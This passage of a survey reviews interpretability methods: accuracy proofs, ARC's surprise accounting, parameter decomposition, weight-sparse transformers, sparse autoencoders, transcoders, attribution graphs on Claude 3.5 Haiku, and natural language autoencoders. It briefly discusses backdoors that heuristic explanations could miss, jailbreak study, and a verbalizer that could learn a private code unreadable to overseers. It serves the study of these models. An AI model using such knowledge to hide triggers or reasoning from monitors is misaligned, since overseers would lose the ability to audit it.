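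Proofs can also help settle disagreements. Two research teams had published different explanations of networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either explanation. From their own explanation, which uses structure that both teams had missed, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The proof ran only three times as fast as checking every input, and the guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, but the test did separate explanations that all seemed plausible.

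### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest-number networks, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming instead that there is no pattern until someone points one out. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but a tenth is the natural guess. ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new evidence of a pattern.

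ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. This explanation estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did.

Surprise accounting is ARC's way of scoring such explanations. Like minimum description length, it adds two costs, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

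ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-off inputs. It has two halves joined by a final gate and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. Knowing that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, reduces the surprise to about 0.42 bits.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
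|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete pattern means one half always gives the opposite answer to the other, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit by choosing the first half at random and then negating it, so there is no further structure to find.

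The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise, so a researcher judging it by that score would have little reason to keep it. Yet adding seven more bits makes the explanation complete. A partial explanation can therefore look nearly worthless when it is most of the way to a complete one, which is a problem for any automated search that improves explanations one small step at a time.

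A heuristic explanation gives up the guarantee. If it assumes there are no undiscovered patterns, it could miss a backdoor, a behaviour someone has hidden in the network that only a secret trigger sets off. ARC proposes training the explanation alongside the network so that it accounts for whatever training puts into the network. This would require the developer's cooperation from the start.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) predicted the average output of a network without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some finer statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, sometimes by a factor of more than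 100. In estimating how often extreme outputs occur, its advantage grew as those outputs became rarer. But these networks have random weights, so it is safe to assume they contain no hidden patterns. Training creates such patterns, and trained networks remain an open problem for the method.

### Splitting the weights into parts

We can evaluate an explanation with a proof or a surprise score, but someone has to find the explanation first. Parameter decomposition looks for one by splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a part with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a part with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second part outputs zero for the input (1, 1), so the first part alone explains the result, and the reverse is true for the input (1, −1).

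*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for such parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might involve neurons in several layers and still be one part. The paper's algorithm estimates how much each part affects the output for a given input, keeps those with the largest effect, and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest.

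They tested the algorithm on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One stores more features than its activations have dimensions, another computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third does the same across several layers. The algorithm recovered the known mechanisms in all three with a small error. It needed too much memory for much larger networks, because each part takes up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a more efficient successor, which splits each matrix into small pieces and tests them by weakening random combinations of the pieces that an input doesn't need.

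*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token.

Keeping only the parts that the method marks as needed raises the original model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability roughly a quarter lower on average. The loss in performance looks larger in terms of training compute, since the reduced model performs only as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. With all the parts in place, the model matches the original at 82% of its training, so most of the shortfall comes from leaving out the parts that each input supposedly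 doesn't need.

Good predictions aren't enough to show that the parts are real. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine making up a separate part for each training text, designed only to give the right output for that text. Each explanation would be short and accurate but reveal nothing about the network. To rule this out, they require that removing the unneeded parts, completely or partially and in any combination, must change the output little. An algorithm then searches for the most damaging combination.

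Their model passes this test only if the search is short. After 20 steps, the difference between its output probabilities and the original's was 0.83 on a standard scale where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps it was 40. Removing some sets of supposedly irrelevant parts therefore severely changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such a search would be too strict, since an adversary can exploit noise that never matters in practice. They don't know how much resistance is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

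They also tried using the parts to edit the model. They found a part that predicts the ends of text emoticons and changed it by hand so that the model would favour an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit, but fine-tuning on ten examples had more side effects across the whole dataset. They chose this example because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, so it doesn't show how often such edits would work.

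The largest model that parameter decomposition had reached by late 2026 was Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, but researchers had decomposed only one of its roughly 250 weight matrices. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained the parts to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's. They also tied each part to a feature in the activations, which gives the method a training signal close to the matrix. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, they showed an AI judge four texts on which a part is active and one on which a different part is active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge succeeded 62% of the time for their parts and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, for parts found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

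This progress came partly from dropping the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, which was the safeguard against made-up parts. Cao and colleagues dropped it because including it had mixed or negative effects. The largest language model that anyone had decomposed as a whole was still the one with 67 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 42,000 times as large.

### Networks trained to be simple

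Researchers at OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by training new networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

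The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

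The best evidence for these explanations is a failure that they predicted. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues gave the full model long nested lists, it wrongly closed them with a single bracket. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that only summarised the original test cases would not have predicted the failure.

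Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's time. The explanations cover how the circuits perform their tasks, but the circuits' parts have other uses. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand.

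In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied how much of a weight-sparse transformer can be explained without choosing a task first. They had a language model write a short program predicting where in a text a given weight matters. To test the program, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only at the predicted places. The program passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight only at the other places repaired at most 25%.

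In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 37% of the nonzero weights had a program that passed on the text the language model had seen, but only 15% had one that worked reliably on ten fresh samples of text. The figure for fresh text was 9.6% in a second sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model still lack a reliable description. A description that passes covers only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it does there.

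Making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The team concludes that sparse training can't fully explain frontier models or produce interpretable replacements for them.

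To get around this, they propose a bridge that connects a sparse model to an existing ordinary model. They train the sparse model together with a set of translators, one before each attention step and each neuron step. Each translator converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training rewards both accurate translation and good predictions when the computation starts in one model and continues in the other. A researcher can then find a meaningful part in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the ordinary model.

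Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. These two edits on a small model are only a first demonstration. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest building bridges only for a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would save computing but leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

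### Size is not the only difficulty

Despite these successes, some networks far smaller than any of these language models remain unexplained, so scale may not be the main obstacle to fully explaining large models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One example, given in Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Hilton proposes a test of full understanding in which researchers use their explanation to estimate a network's loss without running any samples. The estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. Passing this test can be hard even for networks this small. ARC's researchers argue that networks with a few hundred parameters probably need to become easy to understand before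 anyone can fully understand a model with billions.

Large models also lack the exact task definition that made the small ones tractable. The task "output the largest of these four numbers" defines the right answer for every possible input, so a program can prove how often the network gives it. Nobody has written a comparable definition of an honest answer, or of the range of questions people will ask. Without these definitions, there would be no theorem about honesty to prove, even with a perfect method for compressing proofs.

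Circuits for small tasks, such as closing strings and brackets, also offer little evidence about the kind of mechanism a frontier model uses for difficult work. Gao and colleagues hope that the same motifs appear in sparse and ordinary models of every size, but they also consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

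## Replacing a large model's activations with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, not how the weights produce them, so it explains less than a proof or a decomposition of the weights does. But researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and commercial Claude models, and can measure how much each one loses.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

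To train one, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. They usually record the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The autoencoder's encoder converts an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of them are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

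x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (with length 1) and b is a constant. The directions start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them, along with the encoder, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the remaining term is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should learn. People or AI models later work out what a feature represents by examining the texts where it is most active.

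The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder understate every feature's strength. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one feature, with strength 1. Reporting a strength of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives 0.9 instead of 1. At OpenAI, Gao et al. (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Fixing the number of active features in advance removes the need for the penalty, but a simple token then gets as many features as a complicated one. Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

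### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error and still lose details that later layers depend on, because those details may contribute little to the variance. The replacement test checks for this. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace each activation with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They then measure the prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

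Loss recovered compares the result with the original model and with a model whose activation they have removed, usually by setting it to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with activation removed − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activation removed − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 10 with the activation removed, 2.0 in the original model and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is 7.8/8, or 97.5%. This percentage is high partly because the baseline is so poor. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction gives a lower loss. A loss of 10 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, not much better than picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

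A rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the model typically gives the right token 18% less probability, and two generations of a model may differ by only that much. The compute-equivalent is the fraction of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the altered one. For example, if a developer's models improve from a loss of 2.2 to 2.0 when training compute grows tenfold, and replacing the activations raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the altered model has a compute-equivalent of 10%.

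OpenAI's largest GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison because even a very poor explanation can score highly on loss recovered.

The score also depends on what researchers remove. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced the output of a single layer of neurons with its average in three small models, and the loss rose by about 0.1 or less. A reconstruction that adds 0.05 to the loss scores 99.4% if removal adds 8, but 50% if removal adds 0.1. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers removed the same thing in the same way.

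Calculating a compute-equivalent requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and outsiders seldom have such a series. The compute-equivalent is also an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether the performance loss is spread evenly or falls mostly on a few difficult subjects.

### GPT-4: 16 million features

Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 autoencoder on activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They ran the model on stretches of only 64 tokens, which they suspected were too short to show its most interesting behaviour.

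Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead features, which no longer respond to any input. Up to 90% of features died in experiments without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained the dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. These two changes kept the share of dead features to 7%.

They also fitted a formula that predicts GPT-4's reconstruction error from the dictionary size and the number of active features per token. The table shows the predicted errors for 128 active features. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the largest dictionary they trained.

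| Features in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 18% |

According to the formula, the unexplained share never falls below about 17.7%, however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first that such a limit should exist. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary could compress. Leaving out the remainder does little harm if it is only noise, but a reconstruction score doesn't show whether it is.

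Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The computation per token grows in proportion to n, so total computation grows as about n^1.65. Going from 16 million features to a billion would take roughly 900 times as much computation and, by the formula, reduce the unexplained variance by three percentage points. Even this estimate may be too low, because Gao and colleagues point out that if the text grows more slowly than the dictionary, there will eventually be too few examples to learn each feature. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

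The most direct evidence on scaling comes from dictionaries for models of different sizes with GPT-4's architecture. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Getting an autoencoder to work as well on a large model as on a small one therefore takes much more compute.

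### Claude 3 Sonnet and its missing concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three dictionaries of sparse features, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, which left about 12 million.

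Many of the live features had a clear meaning. One responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to errors such as division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. The model predicted an error message when the researchers forced this feature to a high value on correct code, and predicted the output of the bug-free code when they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code. A feature can clearly influence the model even if its dictionary leaves up to a third of the variance unexplained.

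Even the largest dictionary lacked features for much of the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in text. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

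A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". But someone searching for a single New York City feature would not find one. This is a particular problem for safety work, because a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour may be among the rarest inputs a model receives.

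Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest of the three had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Splitting adds detail, but anyone who wants to know whether a text is about San Francisco has more features to check.

### Dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Much of the public work since then has covered every layer of smaller open models instead of one layer of a very large model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends them for studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and cases where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match its internal state. The residual-stream dictionaries for four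 layers of each model have up to a million features. The tools that connect features across all layers exist only for the models with 270 million and one billion parameters.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) did the same for Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but covered only the first nine layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They report the plain rise in prediction loss, which doesn't depend on a baseline.

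Their results show that the fraction of variance explained can be a poor predictor of how much the replacement harms the model. Raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 per token hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, residual-stream reconstructions preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved with depth. For attention-head outputs, the larger dictionary, with 65,000 features, preserved performance less consistently than the one with 16,000.

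Anthropic reported a larger dictionary in 2025, with 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model. These features came from a different kind of network, which researchers designed to show how a model computes one feature from others.

### From features to computations

A sparse autoencoder lists the features in an activation. It doesn't show how the model gets from the features at one layer to those at the next, because the neurons in between remain unexplained. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a layer of neurons, taking the layer's input and predicting its output as a sum of a few features. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that if transcoders replace the neurons, the direct effect of one feature on a later one has a simple form:

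contribution = strength of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

The dot stands for a dot product, which measures how well the two directions line up. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, and only the strength changes. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens in the vocabulary would increase one GPT-2 small feature most. They included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish and other European surnames.

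Transcoders did about as well as autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed this into cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of every later layer of neurons. The researchers replaced all of a model's neurons with these features but kept its attention heads. With 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases.

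The 18-layer model's replacement averaged 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary three times as large had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need larger dictionaries.

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the exact difference between the replacement and the original at every layer and copy the attention patterns from the original's run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, but the added differences, called error nodes, have no interpretation.

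An attribution graph maps the computation of this corrected version on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm deletes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The table shows the result for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error nodes and deleted parts.

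| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting gave the 55-node graph. Ameisen and colleagues could generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of about ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then groups nodes with similar roles, which loses more detail.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

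*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. They replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the state as an intermediate step, even though the graph leaves out most of what the model was doing.

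Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They add that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some failures come from copying the attention patterns. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in much smaller models. Other failures come from the errors. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why it refused. The method can therefore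 fail on the kind of unusual prompt that attackers write.

Even with small errors, the replacement might reach the same output through different computations. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's influence on others in the graph with the effect of removing it from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes in the original and in the corrected replacement. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers, and their sizes matched less well with larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations better but predict effects several layers later less accurately.

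The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes one cause. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can write both B and C with a single feature for A, instead of using a separate feature for each step. The output is right, but the graph shows no link from B to C, so a reader would wrongly predict that changing B has no effect on C. In a toy model with a known circuit, the researchers found that cross-layer transcoders do rewrite long chains as sums of single steps, and that the usual penalties for using features can encourage this. They found preliminary signs of a similar problem in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

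Despite these problems, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the graphs, with results on the website Neuronpedia.

### Whether the features are the right ones

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the concepts that the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats these as separate goals. For a model whose only inputs are red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, one dictionary could have features for red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time. Another could have a feature for each of the four combinations, with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

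Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with one active feature per token. Such a dictionary could reconstruct every activation by storing each possible one as a feature, without explaining any of them.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve, roughly a "say 'during'" feature, and found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

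If many dictionaries fit the same activations, two training runs may produce different ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the effect of training data size. In one set of runs, loss recovered was 0.972 after 5 million tokens and 0.977 after 50 million, and an automated interpretability score rose only from 0.659 to 0.671. The researchers conclude that similar performance does not guarantee that autoencoders have found the same features. A claim such as "feature 4,217 represents deception" may therefore hold only for one dictionary. Other teams can still check it by changing that feature and seeing what the model does, but they can't expect to find the same feature in their own dictionary.

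Other researchers study which information survives in a reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits simple classifiers to the original activations and to the reconstructions, and trains the autoencoder to make the two sets of classifiers agree. Its main language-model experiment, on GPT-2 small, looked for a setting that reduced the disagreement by at least 10% while keeping the reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary autoencoder's. Success on this measure would show that a new classifier can still read the information, but not that the model's own later layers can use it, which is what the replacement test measures.

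Describing the features in words loses still more information. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing each feature's true strength with one predicted from short text patterns and running the rest of the model. This explained more of the model than a weak baseline that uses only which token tends to follow which. They also found that many of the features in GPT-4 did not have one clear meaning.

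Labels can be wrong even for simple features. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature in an addition circuit "the sum ends in 5", based on texts where it was active, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every sum of two numbers below 100. Most concepts can't be tested this completely, including the many kinds of refusal they also found.

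### Averaging over a whole turn

Long texts create a different problem. A dictionary with 100 active features per token produces 50,000 feature readings for a 500-token answer, and most of them concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic, which used autoencoder features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, has looked for ways to shorten the list. One is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Another is a sparse autoencoder trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn (one message from the user or the model), which produces about 100 readings for the same 500-token answer.

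*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains why averaging activations over a turn should favour broad concepts. Anything that stays the same throughout the turn, such as its topic, remains in the average, while whatever varies from token to token mostly cancels out. If the variation is random, averaging over 100 tokens shrinks it to a tenth of its size. Training also takes little compute. One pass over the data used about 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary autoencoder, and took an hour and a half on four graphics processors.

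Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. When asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, the model answered 95 instead of the correct 88. The strongest features in the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest features in the turn-averaged autoencoder were about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

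The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of autoencoder. Using only a list of active features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary features did better partly because they often contain exact words or phrases from the turn. But when Claude had to choose which list described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

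The shorter list loses more information but is still the better summary for most turns. This supports the view that an explanation's usefulness depends on which details it drops, as well as how many. However, the judge in the preference test compared the features with the conversation's text, not with the model's computation, so a list could win by describing the text well even if it missed what the model was doing internally. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

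## Describing a large model's activations in English

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in a few short passages of English, whereas even a turn-averaged autoencoder leaves an auditor with a list of features to interpret. Training scores the passages by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of the commercial models Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so this is one of the few interpretability methods with results on a model near the frontier.

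### From activation to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two models, a verbalizer that describes an activation in text and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that text. Both start as copies of the target model, whose activations they are meant to explain. For the three Claude models, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's list with the activation, scaled by a constant, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The verbalizer never receives the text the target model was processing. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes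 the passages, and a simple learned map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a snippet that stops at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary mentions the need to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon, and the formal style of a historical chronicle. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.

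The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no summaries. Write h for the activation and ĥ for the reconstructor's estimate. The verbalizer's reward is:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² = −2(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The second form holds because the researchers first scale every activation to length 1, which discards its original length. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. The fraction of variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

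### What the reward leaves out

The reward doesn't require the text to be true or readable. A private code that only the reconstructor could decode would score well, and so would a copy of the original text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the wording learned in it keep the explanations in English. The verbalizer can't copy the whole input because the explanations are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, though it does sometimes quote a sentence.

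Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much an autoencoder's score depends on whether its explanations are true. Using Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, they gave one autoencoder a normal warm start and warm-started another on summaries that they had asked Claude to write with every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the second explained 68%. In the first autoencoder's explanations, 7.6% of the claims fitted the text, compared with 0.7% in the second's.

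Part of the reason may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on one passage. Explanations from the open models usually end with a passage about the final token, and Claude kept quoting that token correctly even when told to lie. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on this last passage alone, it explained 67% of the variance. The forum post *Some observations about NLA explanations* similarly reports that, for Gemma 3 12B, deleting the last passage damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two.

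The reward removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in a warm start, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. But a false statement about the right subject can remain because it still helps the reconstructor.

### How much the text compresses

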